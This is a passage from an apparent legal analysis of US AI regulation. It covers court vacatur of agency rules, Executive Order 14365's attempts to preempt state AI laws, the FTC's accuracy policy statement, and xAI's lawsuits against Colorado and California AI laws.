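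The government has had more success switching sides at the Supreme Court. In *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026), the justices threw out a D.C. Circuit judgment against the gas industry and told the lower court to reconsider in light of the government's new position. The case concerned Biden-era efficiency standards for some gas furnaces and other equipment, which the government now considers flawed, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Vacates D.C. Circuit Ruling on Biden-Era Gas Appliance Standards*. The Supreme Court's ruling left the standards in place but gave the industry another chance to challenge them.

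Even the soot rule has so far had less effect than its win in court suggests. States have to plan pollution cuts only after EPA formally identifies the areas that exceed the limit, and two groups of plaintiffs sued in April 2026 because EPA had not done so. The ruling may also help EPA loosen the standard. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that EPA now knows it can revise the standard early without a thorough review, though it would still need public comments, evidence and a reasoned explanation.

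### Who benefits when a court finds a rule unlawful

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions. These orders stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who did not sue. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if other people happen to benefit.

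The Court left open whether the APA lets judges vacate an agency's rule for everyone. In a separate opinion in *CASA*, Justice Kavanaugh stressed the difference between vacatur and an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law*. Lower courts have since continued to vacate rules.

Section 706 of the APA instructs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the dispute is over what "set aside" means. Courts have long understood it to mean canceling the action. The government argues that a court should only disregard the rule in the case before it, so that the ruling protects no one but the plaintiffs.

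Administrations of both parties have taken this position. Biden's solicitor general defended it at a 2022 Supreme Court argument, where Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical," according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). WilmerHale's *United States Asks The Supreme Court To End "Universal" Preliminary Relief* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration also asked the Court to limit judges' power to suspend a rule for everyone while a case is pending. When Trump's Justice Department argued against vacatur in a federal appeals court, Texas (2025) and other states defended it. Justice Gorsuch has expressed doubts about vacatur, while Justice Kavanaugh has written that the APA authorizes it.

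The Fifth Circuit case *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), which may settle the matter, concerns a 2021 rule on surprise medical bills. To resolve disputes over those bills, insurers calculate a typical price from their contracts with doctors. The rule required them to count "ghost rates," which are contract prices for services the doctor never provides and can be as low as $1. In August, the full court held that counting these rates violated the statute.

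The agencies had issued the rule as an interim final rule, without prior comment, and then told the court that it was impracticable to work out which services a doctor actually provides. The judges found this "awkward, to say the least," because the agencies could have asked doctors during a comment period. An interim AI safety rule on model testing would reach companies sooner, but the agency might later have to defend it without the information that laboratories and developers could have supplied in comments.

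The Fifth Circuit left two parts of the No Surprises Act rule canceled for everyone but reversed the cancellation of a third, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (2026). In October 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows judges to cancel a rule for everyone, as Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports. The request was still pending in mid-November.

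Supporters of vacatur argue that a rule without legal authority is equally unlawful for everyone it covers, so people should not have to sue one by one. Ronald Levin, a law professor quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026), says that canceling such a rule for everyone is sometimes "the only sensible solution." Opponents argue that challengers can often choose a sympathetic court, where a single loss for the government ends a policy that other judges might have upheld. That is roughly what happened when a Texas court set aside the ban on noncompete agreements.

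### One developer's lawsuit and one state's lawsuit

The Supreme Court's answer would affect the invented testing rule differently depending on who sues.

| Successful lawsuit | If courts can vacate for everyone | If courts can protect only the parties |
|---|---|---|
| A developer defeats the testing rule | No developer has to test | The winner can stop testing, but its rivals cannot |
| A state defeats the repeal of the rule | Every developer has to test again | Unclear, because the rule never applied to the state |

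Limiting relief to the parties would seem to protect the testing rule from a developer's lawsuit, because the Office could still enforce the rule against everyone else while it appealed or fixed the defect. This protection would be substantial for a rule that covers thousands of small clinics, since most of them would never sue.

A rule for the most capable AI models might cover fewer than ten companies, all with good lawyers. Once one company won a ruling that exempted only itself, the others would have a strong reason to sue, separately or through a trade association, because they would still be paying for tests and waiting for laboratory slots while a rival released models without testing. The rule might last some months longer than it would under vacatur, but probably not years unless other courts disagreed with the first one. In the meantime, the exempt developer might be the one whose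 models most needed testing.

The state's lawsuit is harder. Suppose the Office repeals the rule without considering outside laboratories, and a state sues because its public hospitals had used the test results to decide which models to buy. If the court can vacate the repeal, the testing rule comes back into force. If "set aside" means only "disregard," it is unclear what the court should do, because nobody is enforcing the repeal against the state. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, warns that people a rule does not regulate may then have no remedy.

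The state could ask for an injunction instead and rely on *CASA*'s discussion of complete relief. It would argue that a developer normally releases the same model nationwide, so the Office can't restore testing for one state without restoring it for all. This argument is plausible, but the state would have to win it separately, after proving that the repeal was unlawful. A ban on universal vacatur would therefore hurt people who sue to save an AI safety rule more than companies that sue to escape one, and the law of standing already favors those companies.

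A ban on court orders that cancel a rule for everyone would help supporters of durable rules by making it less useful for a new administration to lose a case on purpose. At present, an administration that dislikes a rule can stop defending it and let a court cancel it. In 2022, Chief Justice Roberts and three other justices criticized the Biden administration for using an adverse court ruling to get rid of a Trump-era immigration rule without notice and comment. If a judgment protected only the plaintiffs, the agency would still have to repeal the rule for everyone else.

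Vacatur does not guarantee that companies will change their behavior either. In 2023, a district judge canceled the method for calculating prices in the medical billing case, as Bloomberg Government's *Full Fifth Circuit Hears Fight Over Surprise Medical Billing Law* notes. Yet in April 2026 the agencies extended a policy of enforcement discretion for those who still used it, this time until October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's letter in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026). A state that won back the testing rule could face the same problem if the Office declined to enforce it.

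## Federal attempts to override state AI laws without a statute

Repealing a federal AI rule does not remove any state AI law, and it can leave state laws more secure because only valid federal law can override them. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sets out five ways for federal agencies to act against state AI laws under existing statutes. Congress had considered a moratorium on such laws that year but had not passed one. By early December 2026, the order had produced a team of litigators and a proposed policy statement, but no binding federal rule that overrides a state AI law.

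### Five instruments, most of them late

In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complains that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, especially startups. He also objects that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order tells federal officials to take steps that might displace state laws, but does not claim to displace any itself.

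| Instrument | Responsible agency | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | A memo of January 9 set it up; no court has ruled on its theories |
| List of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No reliable record of publication |
| Conditions on broadband grants | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Postponed, and still missing at the end of September |
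| Policy statement on deception | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | A proposal on July 1, not yet final in late November |
| Proceeding on a federal reporting standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until Commerce publishes the list |

Much of the plan depends on the Commerce list, which must include at least the state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. States with laws on the list would lose some broadband money, and the Justice Department could use the list to choose which laws to challenge. S&P Global reported that Commerce expected to publish it by March 11, but there is no reliable public record that it did. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*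 (2026) identified the order, a White House framework for legislation and the FTC's proposed statement as the main federal attempts of the past year.

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." A leaked draft had also criticized SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Trump signed a version without either passage. Bullock still thought agencies would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar law in New York.

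### The task force and the burden of fifty sets of rules

The administration's best policy argument is that the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, because a developer usually releases the same model across the whole country. A startup also may not be able to pay lawyers to follow every legislature, as a large company can. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the order, counted about 1,400 state AI bills in the first half of 2026, after more than 1,200 in 2025 (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026).

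Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills burden the national market too heavily, and that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap. Their argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial interest in the outcome.

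The order directs the task force to make this argument in court, but recent precedent weighs against it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state law usually violates the dormant Commerce Clause only if it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. State AI laws generally treat a developer the same wherever it is based.

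The administration can still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* preserved that test. But in *Pike*, the state had required a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona to promote Arizona's growers, and the Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to decide that the burden its safety protocols place on commerce clearly exceeds their benefits. Bullock doubts that a federal court would overrule New York's legislature on that question, and he is probably right about a law on protocols and transparency. A state licensing law that delayed a model's release nationwide would be harder to defend.

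The number of bills also exaggerates the burden. EPIC notes that more than 80% of them were sent back to be redrafted and that most cover narrow subjects, such as deepfakes or chatbots used by children. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that legislators have moved from sweeping bills to more targeted ones. The patchwork is still growing, however. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes an industry group's finding that both parties were interested in regulation.

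The task force may also argue that "existing Federal regulations" preempt a state law. The administration has weakened this argument by deregulating. Trump revoked the reporting duty for developers, and the health department is removing the AI requirements in HTI-1, which leaves few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado rewrote it in May 2026 before any court ruled.

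### Conditions on broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. After it cut the program's construction costs in 2025, about $21 billion was left over. "Non-deployment" money pays for things other than building networks. The order requires NTIA to deny this money, as far as federal law allows, to states with laws on the Commerce list.

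NTIA announced in March 2026 that it needed more time to issue guidance on non-deployment funding (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised Congress guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency set aside some of the money for another round of construction but said more guidance on other uses would not come soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Six senators from both parties complained at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The delay has affected states that never passed an AI law as well as those that did.

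If NTIA withholds the money, a state would argue that Congress divided it by formula and never let NTIA use it to influence unrelated laws. A federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument in November 2025. The Department of Transportation had required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of receiving its grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

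Under the Spending Clause, a grant condition must be clear when the state accepts the money, related to the program's purpose, and not coercive. NTIA announced each state's share of BEAD in June 2023, long before anyone proposed a condition about AI laws. To link AI laws to broadband, the order requires NTIA to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this link implausible, since a transparency duty for AI developers does not stop an internet provider from laying cable.

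The states' biggest problem is getting a court to apply these principles. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions about BEAD from the APA, much as it did for BIS's export controls. In suits under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state would have to argue that its claim that NTIA lacks authority does not arise under that statute. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but the exception is narrow. Bullock thinks the states have at least a decent chance, but says nobody knows for sure.

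A related dispute may come to court first. Roth has said that NTIA will withhold BEAD money from states that enforce net neutrality or require low-cost broadband plans, but Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* reports that legal analysts doubt she can. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California took its BEAD money in November 2026 while disputing the conditions. Because those state laws at least concern broadband, NTIA will have little hope of defending a condition about AI if it loses that dispute.

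The threat can work without a court victory, because a rural state with a small budget may drop an AI bill to avoid years of delay, while California has the money to wait. The order also calls for every agency to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, but sets no deadline for that review. Such a condition might survive under some grant statutes that give agencies broad discretion, so the result would vary by program.

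### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Trump's order required it to explain when this ban displaces state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the reasoning, which has four steps:

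1. AI companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems try to give accurate output that serves the user's objectives.
2. A company that steers its system toward some other, undisclosed objective therefore misleads its users.
3. A state law that makes developers liable for discriminatory results pushes them to steer in this way.
4. Obeying a state law is no defense to deception under federal law, so the state law gives way where it requires deception.

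Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count, because the FTC attributes them to the limits of the technology. A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service may not suffice. The FTC's main example of a suspect law is Colorado's revised act, which could make a developer liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product. In its press release (FTC, 2026), the commission calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

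The administration does not need a new statute for this argument, because a court can find implied preemption whenever a company cannot obey both section 5 and a state law. The FTC has also applied section 5 to many new technologies. Sayyed (2026), in a comment that partly supports the proposal, agrees that AI products are not exempt and cites recent cases against companies that misrepresented what their AI could do.

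### Can a company obey both laws?

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by how long they are likely to stay. The company discovers that the software marks down older people, and reduces the effect because it would otherwise be liable for discrimination under state law. If the original scores were wrong about older applicants, the change made the software more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that training data contain biases and that responsible companies correct them to get better results.

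But older applicants might really leave sooner, for instance because they retire. In that case the FTC has identified a real problem, because the adjusted ranking would be a worse forecast and an employer who believed it was the best available would be mistaken.

The company can avoid deceiving the employer by disclosing the adjustment. Bullock observed that Colorado's original act covered only "unlawful" discrimination, did not appear to require any false output, and imposed many disclosure duties. The act that replaced it also relies on notices. If a disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC accepts, the company can obey both laws, so they do not directly conflict. A state law that required a company to lie to its customers would be different, but the FTC would have to identify such a law.

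The FTC could argue instead that the state law obstructs the purpose of section 5, because it pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. That claim is weaker, because states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside section 5 for decades, and Congress has let them. The attorneys general and EPIC also say that reasonable consumers expect a company to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. EPIC adds that biased software may itself violate section 5, and it cites the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

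In a joint comment with two other groups, EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC would probably answer that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. But its demand for prominent disclosures fits poorly with the order, which tells Commerce to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information.

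The theory barely applies to laws like SB 53, which require developers to publish their safety protocols but do not specify how a model should answer. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen departs from the user's request, but the large developers publish policies on such refusals, so the refusals would be hard to call secret.

### What a policy statement can do

BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one, since the APA does not require the agency to do so. Even if the FTC finalizes the statement, Colorado can still enforce its law, and a company that relies on the statement to ignore that law takes a risk. States might have trouble challenging the statement directly because it may not be a final agency action. EPIC thinks the statement's real purpose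 is to discourage companies from following state laws by threatening them with federal cases.

A court deciding whether section 5 displaces a state law would owe the FTC's conclusion no deference. That was true even before *Loper Bright*. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared, in the preamble to a rule on drug labels, that federal law displaced certain claims by injured patients. The Supreme Court gave this declaration no weight, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position and had not let the states or the public comment on the new one. The FTC may have taken comments in 2026 to avoid the same criticism. Its change of position is harder to explain, because Bullock found no earlier case in which the agency had used the ban on deception to displace state civil rights or consumer protection laws.

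The FTC could write a binding rule on deceptive practices, but Congress has made that process slower than ordinary notice and comment by requiring the agency to show that the practice is widespread and to offer an informal hearing. The FTC also cannot regulate the states. In 1989 it issued a rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), holding that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the FTC Act. A rule on AI would therefore have to regulate the developers, and it would displace only state laws that conflicted with its requirements.

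The FTC could move faster by suing one developer for deception. If it won an order forbidding exactly what a state law required, the developer could show a judge a real conflict between the order and the state law. To win that order, the FTC would have to prove that the developer's conduct was likely to mislead reasonable users in a way that mattered to them, which it can assume when it issues a general statement.

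### An FCC reporting standard

The FCC's part of the plan is aimed most directly at safety laws. The order calls on the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets are SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC had already raised state AI laws in a 2025 proceeding on obstacles to building wired networks, and EPIC filed objections there that December.

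The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Bullock reports that even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, concluded that using the act to preempt state AI laws would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* illustrates the limits on the FCC's power with a 2016 case in which an appeals court overturned the agency's attempt to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks.

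*Mozilla v. FCC*, a 2019 D.C. Circuit decision on net neutrality, is an even closer precedent. The FCC had given up most of its authority over broadband and then tried to stop states from regulating it. The court struck down that blanket prohibition because an agency that lacks power to regulate a subject also lacks power to preempt state laws on it. To displace state reporting duties for AI developers, the FCC would likewise first have to establish that Congress had authorized it to impose such duties itself.

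Before 2024, the FCC could at least have asked courts to defer to its view of its own authority. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that *Chevron* deference applied even to an agency's view of how far its authority extended. *Loper Bright* ended that deference in 2024. The major questions doctrine is another obstacle, since the FCC would be claiming power over a huge industry under a 1934 statute. Even if nobody challenged the standard within 60 days, the 2025 ruling on junk faxes might still allow a state to dispute the FCC's reading of the statute when enforcing its own law.

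### What agencies can already override

The attorneys general rely on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which held that an agency may preempt state law only within the authority that Congress has delegated to it. They contrast section 5 with the federal statute on cigarette labels, in which Congress expressly barred certain state requirements. Several statutes that already apply to AI products contain clauses of that kind:

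- **Cars.** Once the Department of Transportation has a safety standard in force, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. The department could set a standard for how automated driving systems respond to pedestrians, and conflicting state standards would fall.
- **Medical devices.** States may not add safety requirements to those that federal law sets for a device. Courts apply this mainly where the FDA has imposed specific requirements, as it does when it approves a high-risk device, so it could protect the maker of an approved diagnostic AI.
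- **Telecommunications.** The FCC can override a state law that prevents a company from providing a telecommunications service. That might cover a ban on using AI to run a phone network, but it would not cover safety rules for a chatbot.

The department or the FDA would have to issue an actual requirement first, and defend it in court if someone sued. Congress can also expressly protect state law. For example, the robocall statute that the FCC applied to AI voices preserves stricter state rules on calls within a state.

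No existing statute gives an agency comparable power over state safety laws for frontier models. The Defense Production Act comes closest on reporting, and BIS could use it to revive its 2024 proposal. But a developer could send quarterly reports to BIS and still publish the protocols that SB 53 requires, so the federal rule would not displace the state one. To make a federal reporting standard the only one, the administration would need Congress to bar states from requiring more.

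## Lawsuits against state AI laws

A company that objects to a state AI law can sue the official who enforces it rather than wait for a federal agency to override the law. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued officials in California, Colorado and Minnesota. Federal judges refused to block the California and Minnesota laws. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law for the time being, then replaced it before any judge had decided whether it was constitutional.

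### Five grounds for attacking a state law

The APA applies only to federal agencies. A state legislature does not have to answer comments or give a court its reasons, so nobody can use the APA to attack a state statute as arbitrary and capricious. Challengers argue instead that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law:

- **Free speech.** Under the First Amendment, courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content, unless the state proves that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that forces people to speak can also fail, but courts are more lenient when a state makes businesses disclose plain facts about their products.
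- **Equal protection.** A state needs an exceptionally strong justification to treat people differently because of race, and a strong one to do so because of sex.
- **Vagueness.** A law must tell people clearly enough what it forbids, so that they can obey it and officials cannot make up its meaning as they go.
- **The dormant Commerce Clause.** A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively.
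- **Preemption.** A state law gives way where it conflicts with valid federal law.

The remedy also differs, because a federal court can vacate an agency rule but can block a state statute only by ordering a named official not to enforce it. After the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on universal injunctions, that order will normally protect only the people who sued.

Most rulings so far concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues. To get one, the challenger must show that it will probably win the case and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The court also weighs the harm to the state and the public. A company that is denied an injunction can still win the case.

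### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, schooling and health care. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and disclose how they evaluated and reduced it. Businesses that used the systems, which the law called deployers, had a similar duty of care and also had to adopt a risk management policy and assess each system's impact every year.

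The definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful differences in "treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. Software can have such an impact unintentionally. For example, a lender's software that never sees an applicant's race might still reject far more Black applicants because it marks down certain neighborhoods. The lender would have had to look for this disparity and, if it was unlawful, take reasonable care to prevent it. The definition exempted efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

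Polis expressed reservations when he signed Colorado's law, and News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists five other prominent Democrats with similar concerns. One of them was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law and defend it in court. Legislators could not agree on amendments but postponed the law until June 30, 2026.

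### What xAI and the Justice Department argued

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. Its free speech claim was that the law would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to match Colorado's views on fairness. Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* reports that xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as protected expression. NetChoice, the trade group in that case, likewise argues that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments.

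The free speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's essay about racial justice than for a score that a bank uses to reject a loan, and SB 24-205 was mainly about decisions like the loan rejection. Laws against discriminatory lending already limit how banks may use such scores. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett also suggested that an AI tool's choices might not count as its owner's expression.

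xAI's commerce claim was that a company with no office in Colorado would have to follow the law everywhere if its system affected a single Colorado resident. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the 2023 case about California's pork law, when it refused to recognize a near-automatic ban on state laws that affect business elsewhere. The company also called several terms too vague, including "reasonable care" and, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), "historical discrimination." Courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for generations, so "historical discrimination" was the better target.

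On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never intervened in a case about state AI regulation before. It made only equal protection claims, and xAI had also raised one. First, it argued that the law compelled discrimination, because a business facing liability for statistical disparities would adjust its software by race and sex to remove them. Second, it argued that the law's exemption for diversity authorized discrimination.

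The department did not argue that the law burdened interstate commerce, although President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws had told it to use that theory. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) adds that the department's press statement did not mention the task force created by that order. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* points to one likely reason for the narrow complaint. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The judge therefore had to let the department in, and did so the same day.

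The department's first claim, if accepted, would have consequences far beyond AI. Federal employment law has prohibited some unintentional disparities since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and the Court has never held that prohibition unconstitutional. But Justice Scalia warned in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide the question. As for the second claim, the exemption lifted only a duty under this one statute, so an employer who rejected applicants because of their race would still have violated other discrimination laws. Yet the exemption named diversity as a goal, and in 2023 the Court had refused to accept diversity as a justification for using race in college admissions. The exemption was probably the part of the law most likely to fail, and legislators could delete it and keep the rest.

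### The agreement not to enforce

The Justice Department, xAI and Weiser asked the court on the day of the intervention to put the case on hold. They pointed out that legislators might replace the law before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order has three main parts:

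1. Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
2. This also protects violations of any law that replaces SB 24-205 in the same legislative session.
3. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules under whichever law is then in place.

If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the court then ruled on April 1, Weiser could never pursue a violation committed before April 16, even though the replacement law takes effect on January 1. The wording of the order does not limit it to xAI, so other companies could try to rely on it too, although Cooper and colleagues describe it as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI.

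Judge Chung paused the case because xAI did not object and doing so would save work for the parties and the court. He did not say whether the law was constitutional. The case was still on hold in mid-November.

Colorado lost little under the agreement, because SB 24-205 was not yet in force and the state's attorney general wanted it changed. But supporters of the law's bias duties had no say in the agreement. The docket shows no other party defending those duties, in the way that states kept defending the federal soot standard after EPA changed sides.

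### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado legislators introduced the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (SB 26-189), on May 1. The House passed it 57–6, the Senate approved the final version 34–1, and Polis signed it on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | A duty of reasonable care | Removed, though other discrimination laws still apply |
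| Checks on the system | Risk management programs and yearly impact assessments | Removed, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Exemption for diversity efforts | Included | Removed, along with the definition it belonged to |
| Information from developers to business customers | Required | Kept in a revised form |
| Notice to people affected by a decision | Required | Kept |
| Chance to correct data and ask for human review | Required after an adverse decision | Kept, with human review only where "commercially reasonable" |

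Under the new law, a business that rejects someone with the help of such a system has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

Applicants whom biased software rejects can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and SB 26-189 directs courts to divide the fault between the developer and the business that used the software. If a court finds the developer mostly responsible, the developer cannot rely on a contract that makes its customer pay for the developer's own discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this provision. Colorado replaced a duty to look for bias in advance with clearer liability afterwards. That is cheaper for companies,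 but applicants who never learn that the software was biased are unlikely to sue.

The new law may barely affect xAI. It excludes a chatbot that answers questions or generates content if nobody markets or intends it for decisions of this kind and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. If Grok meets those conditions, xAI will have trouble showing that the law injures it. Grok could face more obligations under a separate Colorado law on chatbots, which from January 1 will require operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI and prepare responses to suicidal users.

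The lawsuit probably made it easier for lawmakers to agree on a rewrite, but it doesn't fully explain why they passed one. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* notes that they had been trying to revise the 2024 law ever since Polis signed it. The old law was also about to take effect, which would have put pressure on them even without the suit. Still, they had failed to agree on more than a delay, and then passed a complete replacement in less than two weeks. The new law also left out both features that the Justice Department had attacked.

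### California's law on training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the law covers models released since 2022 and exempts some models used for cybersecurity, aviation and defense. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that developers don't have to list individual works. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on a drawing might therefore find only the name of a dataset and the dates of collection.

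xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its property without compensation, since a trade secret can count as property. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), he found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets.

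The judge decided only that xAI had not earned an early order, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI could still present evidence about particular datasets that a summary would reveal to competitors.

The appeal may settle a more general issue. A state may usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta told the Ninth Circuit that the law qualifies because the information helps consumers choose between models, and called the information "classic commercial speech." One supporting brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than advertising.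 The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also filed a brief in favor of greater transparency, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

xAI can cite a 2024 ruling in which the same court blocked parts of another California disclosure law. That law made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. AB 2013 is easier to defend because the source and date of a dataset are facts. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Judge Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

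### Bans on deepfakes

California did worse in court when it restricted what people could post. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy for president. That September, California adopted two laws on such material. One let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed in the months around an election, and required parodies to carry a label. The other required large online platforms to remove or label such content.

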